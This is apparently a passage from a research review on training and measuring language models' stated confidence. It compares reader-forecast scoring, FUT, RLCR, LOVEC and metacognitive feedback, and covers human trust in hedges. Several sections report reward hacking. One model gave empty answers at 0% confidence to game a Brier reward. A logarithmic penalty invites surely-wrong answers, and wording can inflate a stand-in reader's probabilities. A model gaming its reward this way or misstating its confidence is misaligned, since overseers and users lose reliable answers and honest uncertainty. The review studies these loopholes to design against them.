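|---|---|---|---|
| Book with a boy in an apple barrel | *Treasure Island*, 75% | Yes | 75% |
| Elements between metals and nonmetals | Metalloids, 70% | Yes | 70% |
| Gene behind Tay-Sachs disease | HEXA, 70% | Yes | 70% |
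| Proteins that help amino acids activate mTORC1, a growth regulator | mTORC1 itself, 70% | No | 10% |
| What Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns | The Maxim gun, 50% | No | 25% |

Two of the three answers at 70% are right, so the gap is about 3 points. The gap is 25 points for the one answer at 75% and 50 points for the one at 50%. The reader ECE is 0.6 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.17, although five answers are far too few to judge a model by.

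Band and colleagues also use an existing theorem to show why calibrated forecasts are useful for making decisions. Suppose the reader's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for saying "I don't know". The reader should give the top answer whenever its probability is above 70%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other threshold gives a lower average loss, and the reader can calculate that average in advance. However, this guarantee covers only the choice between giving the top answer and declining to answer. If missing one disease is much worse than missing another, a doctor also needs the probabilities of the less likely diseases to be right, and reader ECE doesn't measure whether they are.

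### What the method avoids, and what it leaves untested

The apple-barrel paragraph contains "most likely", "I believe" and "I am confident" as well as its percentages. Scoring a reader's forecasts doesn't require anyone to decide which claims these hedges cover or to look the hedges up in a table. It also doesn't require a search for evidence, because the question comes with an answer.

Adding claims that don't help answer the question doesn't improve the model's score. The same paragraph ends by saying the model is certain that the tale is beloved by generations of readers. A claim-by-claim checker might count that as a true claim made with full confidence, but the reader can't use it to identify the book. A paragraph that offers no answer to the question counts as wrong with 100% confidence, so the model can't improve its score by leaving the answer out either.

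This still leaves some of the difficulty to the reader, who has to decide whether to combine overlapping answers. The Maxim paragraph gives 50% to the Maxim gun and another 25% to "the machine gun". The Maxim gun was a machine gun, so a reader could reasonably add the two and forecast 75% for the same wrong answer.

A question also tests only a small part of a paragraph. The paragraph on Tay-Sachs disease falsely adds that a gene called GAA encodes the enzyme beta-glucuronidase, but this error has no effect on the score. The experiments used only one question per paragraph, and the request for the paragraph was a reworded version of that question. Asking more questions would cover more of each paragraph, but someone would have to choose them, which raises some of the same problems as choosing claims.

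### Training a model on a reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues used the same idea to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, in two stages. They took questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and turned each into a request for a paragraph.

In the summary stage, the untrained Llama model wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude 2, a larger commercial model, combined each set of eight into one paragraph, with confidence based on how often each claim appeared. For example, if most drafts named one band and a few named another, the summary would give the first a high probability and the second a low one. The researchers then trained Llama to write such summaries directly. This taught Llama to express how consistent its drafts were, which is close to faithful calibration.

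The forecast stage used the right answers to train the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a reader of the paragraph gave to the right answer, which is a proper scoring rule. The apple-barrel paragraph would score ln 0.75 = −0.29, and the one about mTORC1 would score ln 0.10 = −2.30. A right answer that the paragraph never mentions gets a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the researchers set a minimum probability of 0.0001, which scores −9.2. Giving the right answer a 10% chance therefore scores much better than leaving it out.

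People would have been too slow and expensive as readers during training. The researchers replaced them with two small models, one that lists the possible answers in a paragraph and one that gives each a probability. Because the second model rates the answers separately, its probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. Without a correction, the model being trained could earn a perfect reward with text that made this stand-in reader give every answer 100%. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty:

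reward = ln(probability of the right answer) − λ · |1 − S|

where S is the sum of the probabilities. Suppose the probabilities add up to 1, and the model finds wording that multiplies them all by S, which is greater than 1. It gains ln S and loses λ(S − 1). Since ln S is always smaller than S − 1, the inflation never pays if λ is above 1. The researchers used 5.

A proper scoring rule guarantees perfect calibration only when a model earns the maximum reward, which no real model does. Band and colleagues acknowledge this, but rely on past experience that training on such rules usually improves calibration well before that point.

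### How well did it work?

The main comparison was with a version of Llama also trained with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, but rewarded only for including the right answer. This version didn't hedge, so the researchers treated every answer as 100% confident. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE. SciQ is a set of science exam questions not used in training.

| Test | Rewarded for right answers only | Summary stage | Both stages |
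|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Claude 2 as reader | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| SciQ, Claude 2 as reader | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The large improvement over the unhedged model is easy to get, because that model's ECE equals its error rate and almost any hedging lowers it when a third or more of the answers are wrong. Comparing the two stages is more informative. With Claude 2 as the reader, adding the forecast stage cut ECE by about a third on TriviaQA and SciQ and raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. After both stages, the model did as well with one draft on TriviaQA as Claude's summaries of eight drafts (63.7% accuracy and 0.112 ECE), and it had a lower ECE than the summaries on SciQ.

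A stronger model could get most of this benefit without training. GPT-4 reached 80.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.119 on TriviaQA when given eight examples of such summaries to imitate.

On unfamiliar tasks, a constant guess would have had a lower calibration error than the trained model's stated confidence. If the model had given the same answers but stated 65% confidence in each, which is about its accuracy on TriviaQA, its ECE would have been 0.08 on SciQ and 0.18 on the biographies, instead of 0.213 and 0.266. Unlike a constant guess, the trained model's confidence was informative, since its reliability diagram for TriviaQA covers a wide range of confidence and stays close to the diagonal. But the results tables report only accuracy and ECE, not AUROC or Brier score, so they don't show how much discrimination the training added.

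In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues later rewarded a model for giving accurate numerical ratings of its own sentences, so no reader has to interpret the wording.

### Biographies and vaguer claims

Band and colleagues ran the biography test without forecasts. They had the models write biographies of 500 people, then used Claude 2 to split the text into claims and check them against Wikipedia, much as FActScore does. Claude also turned the hedges into numbers, using a table of ten phrases from Wallsten's research. The table doesn't include "I believe" or "I am confident", which the trained model used very often, so the ECE depends partly on how Claude interpreted them.

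After the summary stage alone, the model's claims were 44.5% accurate, compared with 39.9% for the separate version rewarded only for right answers. The researchers call this surprising and attribute it to a larger share of less precise but true claims.

Their biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One car designer, shows how this happens. The unhedged model gave a year of birth and the dates of several career moves. The trained model used "certain" only for the claim that Byrne had a profound impact on the sport, and it gave his birthplace as possibly Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so even the hedged version would mislead someone who had to name his country of birth.

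Scoring readers' forecasts would catch this if someone asked them where Byrne was born. Claim-by-claim scoring rewards the safe statement about his impact. The biographies therefore show that the model still hedged on a new task, but they are weaker evidence that its readers would forecast well.

### The readers in the experiment

Band and colleagues told both Claude and the human readers to ignore what they already knew. Otherwise, a text's score could reflect the reader's knowledge. Someone who knows the capital of every country will forecast answers to questions about capitals well even after reading nonsense.

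But the human readers were unusual in other ways. They saw the correct answer along with the paragraph, and reported how much confidence the paragraph gave its top answer and whether that answer was right. The researchers told them to read literally. Of 117 people who took a first test, 32 passed, and the researchers hired the best 15. They later dropped five whose judgements no longer agreed well with Claude's.

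The model had trained against a stand-in reader, so it could have learned wording that scored well only with that reader. The similar ECEs for human readers and Claude (0.116 and 0.108) give no sign that it did. However, the human test measures whether careful people can identify the confidence a paragraph expresses, not what they would believe after reading it. Identifying that confidence is fairly easy when the paragraph contains percentages.

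### What people actually believe

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured that belief directly. Its 301 participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, taken from token probabilities. The table gives ECE, then AUROC.

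| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.104, 0.75 | 0.154, 0.75 | 0.141, 0.78 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264, 0.59 | 0.291, 0.60 | 0.165, 0.59 |
| People, hedges matched to the model's confidence | 0.150, 0.69 | 0.225, 0.65 | 0.111, 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models had information that would have helped. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

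The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overestimation. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the set included many more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected 85% accuracy based on the broad sample would therefore overestimate the model's accuracy in the experiment by 22 points.

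These results also show that people don't read unhedged text as literally as Band and colleagues assume. If GPT-4o mini's ordinary explanations are treated as 100% confident, the reader ECE is 0.37. The participants' actual ECE was 0.165, because they had some doubt even when the text expressed none. Literal scoring therefore overstates how much unhedged text misleads people, and so how much hedging would help them.

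For the last row of the table, different participants had seen the same answers with weak, medium or strong expressions of confidence. The researchers kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's own confidence. They chose the cut-offs between the three levels to give good results on the same data, so the figures are somewhat too favourable. But when they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUROC 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

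Better forecasts didn't lead to better answers. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help a reader much if they can't look it up and have no better idea.

#### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. People trusted long ones more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025) similarly reports that, in an experiment with 308 people, explanations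 made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

Reader ECE can miss the effect of length on ordinary readers when it is computed from a literal reader's forecasts. A literal reader makes the same forecast from a 10-word answer and a 100-word answer if both state 70%. If ordinary readers give the longer one 80%, the two answers still get the same score.

#### The wording of a hedge

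*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges change what people do. In the study, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the engine hedged in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted it less and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A table that assigns probabilities to phrases might give both hedges the same value, but people may still act on them differently.

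Small changes in wording may also matter. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% of those that began "I'm pretty certain it's". The study's percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of this difference could be chance. Relying on an answer is also a yes-or-no decision, not a probability. If everyone needs to be about 70% sure before relying on an answer, a slightly stronger phrase can change many people's decisions while barely changing their forecasts.

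#### Confidence labels beside an answer

A chatbot could also show its confidence outside the text. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one exchange about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Many screenshots included an indicator of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer.

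The indicators had little effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the difference would be about 4 percentage points. The type of indicator stopped affecting trust once participants learned whether the answer was right. But a wrong answer reduced trust in the chatbot more if the chatbot had claimed high confidence.

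Interviews with eight young users suggest one reason for the weak effect. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

The much larger effects in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment may come from its design. Participants each judged 40 answers, so they could compare strong and weak wording, and they had to state a probability. Warren and colleagues' participants saw one example and had no decision to make. Daily chatbot use is probably somewhere in between, because people see many answers but aren't asked for a forecast after each one.

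### Whose reading should set the standard?

With a literal reader, researchers can repeat the test with the same instructions, compare models fairly and run it thousands of times during training. The result also depends on what the model wrote rather than on who read it.

However, the method is meant to help people make good decisions, and most people don't read as the instructions require. Training on the forecasts of ordinary users instead might address this, but it could reward inaccurate statements. Suppose users add 10 points to every percentage they read. A model that is 70% confident in its answers would then get the highest reward by writing 60%. Its users would be well calibrated, but anyone who took the number at face value would be underconfident, and the number would no longer express the model's certainty. The model might also learn to adjust people's trust through the length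 of its answers.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* suggests that the conflict also arises in practice. Its 300 participants learned from an image classifier's overcautious probabilities, a corrected version of those probabilities, or yes-or-no predictions alone. The paper reports that a miscalibrated system can improve the calibration of people who learn from it.

Ordinary users also interpret hedges differently from one another. Suppose a model's "probably" claims are right 70% of the time, half its readers take the word to mean 60%, and the other half take it to mean 80%. Scoring the model with a simulated reader that uses the average would show perfect calibration, even though every real reader is off by 10 points. Making the hedge stronger or weaker can't fix this for both groups, but writing "70%" could if readers understood it as the chance that the claim is true. Band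 and colleagues suggest tailoring the wording to particular groups of users, which would require measuring how each group interprets it.

The literal reader is therefore the better standard for comparing models, as long as nobody treats its score as a measure of users' beliefs. A developer who wants to know whether hedges help patients has to test the hedges on patients, let them use their own knowledge and habits, and record their decisions as well as their forecasts.

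## How are models trained to state honest confidence?

To train a model to state honest confidence, researchers need a target for its confidence to match. Band and colleagues used a reader's forecasts. Other researchers have used targets that are easier to compute, such as how often the model gives the same answer or whether the answer is correct. Their experiments use open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

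### Adding hedges to a model's own answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to imitate their own answers with suitable hedges added. They call this Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, or FUT. They used 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and works, many of them obscure, and built the training examples in four steps:

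1. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness.
2. For each answer, a second model finds the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. A table converts that share into one of nine hedges, from "impossible" (10% or less) to "certain" (more than 90%).
4. Another language model works the hedge into the answer.

Suppose a model, asked ten times when the Suez Canal opened, answers 1869 six times, 1867 three times and 1859 once. Each 1869 answer agrees with five of the other nine, or 56%, so it is rewritten as "It is likely that the Suez Canal opened in 1869." The 1867 answers get "unlikely" and the 1859 answer gets "impossible", all without anyone needing to know the correct date. The model then trains on all ten rewritten answers, so it should keep giving each date about as often as before and change only the wording.

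The table shows how FUT affected cMFG, the faithfulness score that gives equal weight to each level of intrinsic confidence.

| | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Request to hedge | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| After FUT | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

A model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.75, so these scores alone don't show that the hedges follow confidence closely. The trained models did vary their hedges, though. The 13B model scored nearly as well on two other sets of factual questions (0.76 and 0.77). Its accuracy fell slightly on all three sets, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA. The main results don't include ECE or AUROC, so they don't show how well the hedges match correctness.

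A version of FUT that needs less computation skips the rewriting and adds a separate sentence such as "It is likely." It scored lower, between 0.59 and 0.73. Eikema and colleagues suggest that models learn hedges more easily when the hedges read naturally.

The phrases used for the lowest confidence could mislead readers because they sound like denials. After training, the 13B model described 54% of its PopQA answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Giving a different name each time is a sign of low confidence, but it isn't grounds for calling any of those names impossible. "I'm guessing, but it may be Bryan Elsley" would express low confidence without denying the answer.

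### Rewarding faithful scores

A model can also learn faithfulness through reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first taught models to give a confidence score for every sentence. The models then wrote several answers to each question, and training favoured those with a higher reward than the group's average. Most of the reward's terms are familiar ones that favour scores close to the model's intrinsic confidence, correct answers, factual calibration and following the format.

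The new part is the metacognitive feedback, which depends on how well the model judges its own faithfulness. After each answer, the model predicts what share of its scores are faithful. If F is the actual share and G is the prediction, the researchers compute

Z = 1 − (G − F)²

When an answer's faithfulness reward is above average, the training method multiplies the excess by 1 + Z. Suppose three of an answer's four scores are faithful, so F is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.75, Z is 1 and the excess is doubled. If it predicted 0.15, Z is 0.64 and the excess is multiplied by 1.64. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no adjustment, so a good self-assessment can't make up for low faithfulness.

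The researchers also used self-assessment to choose the training questions. They asked each model to rate how well its hedges matched its confidence on PopQA questions, then kept the 1,000 highest-rated and 1,000 lowest-rated questions.

The table shows averages over ten datasets, including PopQA. The faithfulness score is a version of cMFG revised for models that use only part of the confidence range, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores in the FUT experiments.

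| | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* instructions | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the feedback | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with the feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

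With *MetaFaith* instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. Both trained models therefore expressed their own confidence more faithfully than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, although those two are much more accurate.

The feedback raised Llama's faithfulness score by 7 points and Qwen's by 32. Without it, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA but between 0.20 and 0.69 on the other nine datasets, so the feedback seems to have helped Qwen apply what it learned to new kinds of questions.

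But the results depended on the choice of training questions. When the researchers trained Qwen on random PopQA questions instead of the selected ones, its faithfulness still reached 0.76, but its accuracy fell to 23%. Such a large drop is surprising because the reward included correctness, and it suggests that anyone using the method needs to check accuracy as well as faithfulness.

Factual calibration probably improved too. The Brier score of Qwen's intrinsic confidence fell from 0.31 to 0.19, and Llama's fell from 0.33 to 0.26. This is indirect evidence, because these Brier scores don't use the confidence the models stated.

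In a second step, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the answer, replacing the scores with hedges that suit the audience. This barely changed faithfulness, which was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Developers can change the style of the hedges without retraining the model.

Human judges preferred the hedges in the rewritten answers to FUT's at least 95% of the time on each of four criteria, which were variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. FUT tended to repeat phrases and sentence patterns, especially in longer answers. But Gemini, a commercial model, wrote the hedges in the rewritten answers, while a small trained model wrote FUT's, so the result partly reflects Gemini's better prose.

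### Rewarding confidence that matches correctness

A model trained on its own consistency has no reason to doubt a mistake that it repeats every time. Training on correctness can teach it to. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and receives the reward

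R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term pays for a right answer, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score.

It might seem that a model could exploit the second term by giving an answer it knows is wrong with 0% confidence, which has a perfect Brier score. To see why this doesn't pay, let p be the probability that the answer is right. The expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so

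expected reward = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, and it is then p². Since p² rises with p, a likelier answer always has a higher expected reward. If 1869 has a 70% chance of being right and 1867 has a 20% chance, the expected reward is 0.49 for answering 1869 with 70% confidence and 0.04 for answering 1867 with 20% confidence. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, has a reward of 0.

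The reward for correct answers is essential. Without it, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for the answer with a 70% chance of being correct and 0 for the one that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. They prevented this by applying the reward only to the part of the output that assessed the answer. Accuracy then stayed at 62%, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR.

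### Why a logarithmic penalty can backfire

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem an equally good penalty. The reward would then be z + ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The best confidence is still c = p, but the expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Chance of being right | Best reward, squared penalty | Best reward, logarithmic penalty |
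|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores worse on average than a surely wrong answer given with 0% confidence. A larger reward for right answers reduces the problem but can't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Even if the reward were 5 instead of 1, the surely wrong answer would still score better whenever the honest attempt had less than about a 2% chance of being right. The squared penalty never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is enough to prevent the problem.

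Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. A model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the squared penalty, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so it had perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

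The same failure didn't occur on ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs, the logarithmic version got 59.5% right with an ECE of 0.07, while the squared version got 62.1% right with an ECE of 0.03. Damani and colleagues suggest that whether a model exploits the penalty depends on its size and training data. The guessing game made the exploit especially easy to find, because the instructions mentioned the invalid answer and most draws were hard to predict.

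Band and colleagues' logarithmic reward doesn't have this loophole, because leaving out the right answer always scores badly.

### How well did RLCR work?

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so the model often lacked the information to be sure of its answer. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong and its confidence in the answer.

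They compared this with training that rewarded only right answers. They also trained a second 7B model to predict whether the resulting model's answers were right, and used its predictions as confidence. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE.

| | HotpotQA | Average of six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7%, 0.54, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.54, 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0%, 0.50, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.50, 0.46 |
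| The same answers, with confidence from a second model | 63.0%, 0.66, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.58, 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.69, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.68, 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers stated high confidence in nearly everything, so almost any training on confidence would have improved its ECE. The second model is a harder comparison. RLCR did slightly better than that model on HotpotQA and was clearly better at discrimination on the other datasets, though RLCR's ECE on those datasets was still high, at 0.21.

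The written analysis accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip it, the ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model that was rewarded only for right answers to write an analysis, its ECE fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

On mathematics problems, training with RLCR instead of rewarding only right answers lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). RLCR's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a separate confidence model. RLCR also reached 0.78 when the model first learned to imitate another model's analyses of 500 solutions, but average accuracy on other subjects then fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. This model often worked out the right answer but then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the instructions raised accuracy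 to 49.8%.

RLCR has been less successful with some newer models. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA and got an ECE of 0.23 and an AUROC of 0.58. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics, which lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% over 437 steps of similar training, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The paper describes its runs as lightly tuned, so better settings might have worked.

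One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. If a model states about 95% confidence in nearly every attempt, training has few chances to reward an answer of 40%, even when 40% would score higher. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes reading confidence from the probabilities of two special tokens, rather than from a number the model writes, and adjusting those probabilities directly towards the right value. Training then doesn't depend on the model producing a range of different numbers.

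#### Stating confidence before the answer

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, train a model to state its confidence before it answers. During training, the model attempts each question several times, and the target for its confidence is the share of correct attempts. The confidence and the answer have separate rewards, each applied only to its own part of the text. This gives the model less incentive to change its answers just to make its confidence look accurate.

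After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics alone, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. The model states its confidence before answering, in only about ten tokens, so a system can send a hard question to a stronger model without first generating an answer. However, this confidence can't reflect mistakes the model makes while answering.

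### Long answers, sentence by sentence

RLCR gives one confidence per answer, but a biography needs many because it makes many claims. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to end each sentence with a confidence from 0 to 10. They trained on about 80% of a set of 7,919 subjects that people had asked chatbots about. A judge model used search results to rate how true each sentence was, also from 0 to 10.

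With both numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, let f be the truth rating and c the confidence. The main part of the reward is the average over sentences of

f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

For any given f, this is highest when c = f. The full reward also includes a small bonus for true sentences.

In principle, this reward has the same loophole as the logarithmic version of RLCR. A model could score higher by writing obvious falsehoods and giving them a confidence of 0 than by attempting facts it is unsure of. In the researchers' published code, a completely true sentence with a confidence of 10 earns 33.1 points, a completely false sentence with a confidence of 0 earns 31.6, and a half-true sentence with an honest confidence of 5 earns 27.7.

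The models showed no sign of doing this. After training, Llama's answers averaged 131 words, down from 134, and their average truth rating was 0.73, up from 0.72. The training also penalized large departures from the original model, which probably made the loophole harder to find.

The researchers compared this reward with two other ways of training. In one, the model learned to imitate examples with accurate confidence scores. In the other, it learned to prefer text with accurate scores over the same text with random wrong ones. They also tested LUQ, an existing method that needs no training and estimates confidence from agreement among several answers. The table shows results for Llama on two datasets not used in training. Each cell gives ECE-M (the version of ECE for partly right answers), followed by the rank correlation between confidence and truth.

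| | Biographies | PopQA subjects |
|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.30, 0.64 | 0.23, 0.63 |
| Imitation | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.28, 0.53 |
| Preference between good and bad scores | 0.06, 0.67 | 0.04, 0.63 |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.11, 0.69 | 0.05, 0.63 |

The two better methods improved on LUQ mainly in calibration, and on PopQA they ranked sentences no better than LUQ did. LUQ's confidence and the stated scores seem to contain different information, because averaging them raised the rank correlation to 0.73 on biographies and 0.70 on PopQA.

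The models also answered short TriviaQA questions, although they had been trained only on long answers. Imitation had the lowest ECE of the three methods, at 0.02, but its AUROC was only 0.56. The logarithmic reward gave an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.69, and preference training gave 0.07 and 0.71. Rewarding Doubt, a method that other researchers used to train directly on TriviaQA, had a much higher AUROC of 0.86 and an ECE of 0.02.

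#### Why did imitation do worse?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that imitation training treats a confidence score like any other word. If the score in the example is 10, imitation training penalizes 9 as much as 0, whereas a reward penalizes 9 much less than 0. To look for this difference, they ranked the scores by the probability each model gave them after a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge. The ranking was in descending numerical order for the model trained with the logarithmic reward, starting with 10, 9 and 8, but began 10, 0, 1, 4 for the model trained by imitation.

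They also point out that imitation shows the model only good scores, while reinforcement learning penalizes bad ones. Their other results fit this explanation better. When they changed the imitation method to account for the distance between scores, calibration got worse, with the ECE-M rising from 0.15 to 0.20. Preference training and the logarithmic reward both taught the model which scores to avoid, and the two resulting models were about equally well calibrated, even though the preference-trained one ranked the scores less neatly.

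The form of the reward also affected calibration. When each model rated a fixed text, the ECE-M was 0.025 with the logarithmic reward, 0.087 with a squared one and 0.108 with one based on the absolute difference. In RLCR, however, the squared penalty did slightly better than the logarithmic one, so neither is best for every task.

### Training for a listener

LACIE, a method from 2024, uses a listener to judge a speaker's answers. According to Damani and colleagues, the speaker's reward depends on how confident the listener is in those answers. The aim was for the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This approach can cover more than explicit hedges, because a listener may also respond to tone or the amount of detail.

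A speaker trained with a listener learns what convinces that particular listener, which may not convince people. Band and colleagues kept the listener but scored its forecasts with a proper scoring rule. RLCR and LOVEC score a stated confidence number directly, so their training doesn't depend on a listener's reaction to the wording.

### What the methods cost

Each method requires different labels for training and different amounts of work when the model answers.

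| | Labels for training | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| FUT | None | A few words of hedging |
| Metacognitive feedback | Right answers | A confidence score per sentence, then a rewrite by a second model |
| RLCR | Right answers | An analysis and a confidence |
| LOVEC | Truth ratings for sentences | A confidence score per sentence |

FUT takes the least computing to train. Generating the examples took 15 hours, and training one model took about two and a half hours on a single high-end graphics card. Developers can also use it on questions without verified answers, because it needs no answer key. Training with metacognitive feedback is also meant to improve faithfulness, but it needs an answer key because its reward includes correctness. Reinforcement learning also requires generating new answers throughout training. RLCR, for example, samples 32 answers to each question.

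The possible loss of accuracy is harder to predict. FUT lowered OLMo 2 13B's accuracy by at most a few points, but in the comparison by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues it lowered Qwen3-8B's from 55% to 38%. That comparison included mathematics and science, and training on short factual answers may have made the model less likely to work through a problem before answering. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy, but mainly because it rewarded correct answers. A fairer test compares it with the same training without a reward for confidence. In that comparison, RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics.

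Training a model to state its confidence can reduce the computation needed when it is used. LOVEC produces its scores as it writes, and processed 792 questions about 20 times faster than LUQ, which has to generate and compare several answers. RLCR's analysis, however, makes answers longer. They averaged 249 tokens on HotpotQA, compared with 92 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Skipping the analysis reduced the average to 113 tokens but raised ECE.

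Cheaper models can also supply the labels for long answers. When Llama 3 8B replaced GPT-4o as the judge for preference training, with the same search results, the calibration error (ECE-M) on the trained model's own sentences rose only from 0.05 to 0.08. But training also teaches the model any mistakes the judge makes. If the judge rates true details low because it finds no evidence for them, the model will learn to doubt obscure facts even when it has them right.

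## Does training improve a model's judgement or only shift its stated confidence?

Training can lower a model's ECE in two ways. The model may get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may rank its answers by confidence exactly as before but state confidence levels that better match its accuracy.

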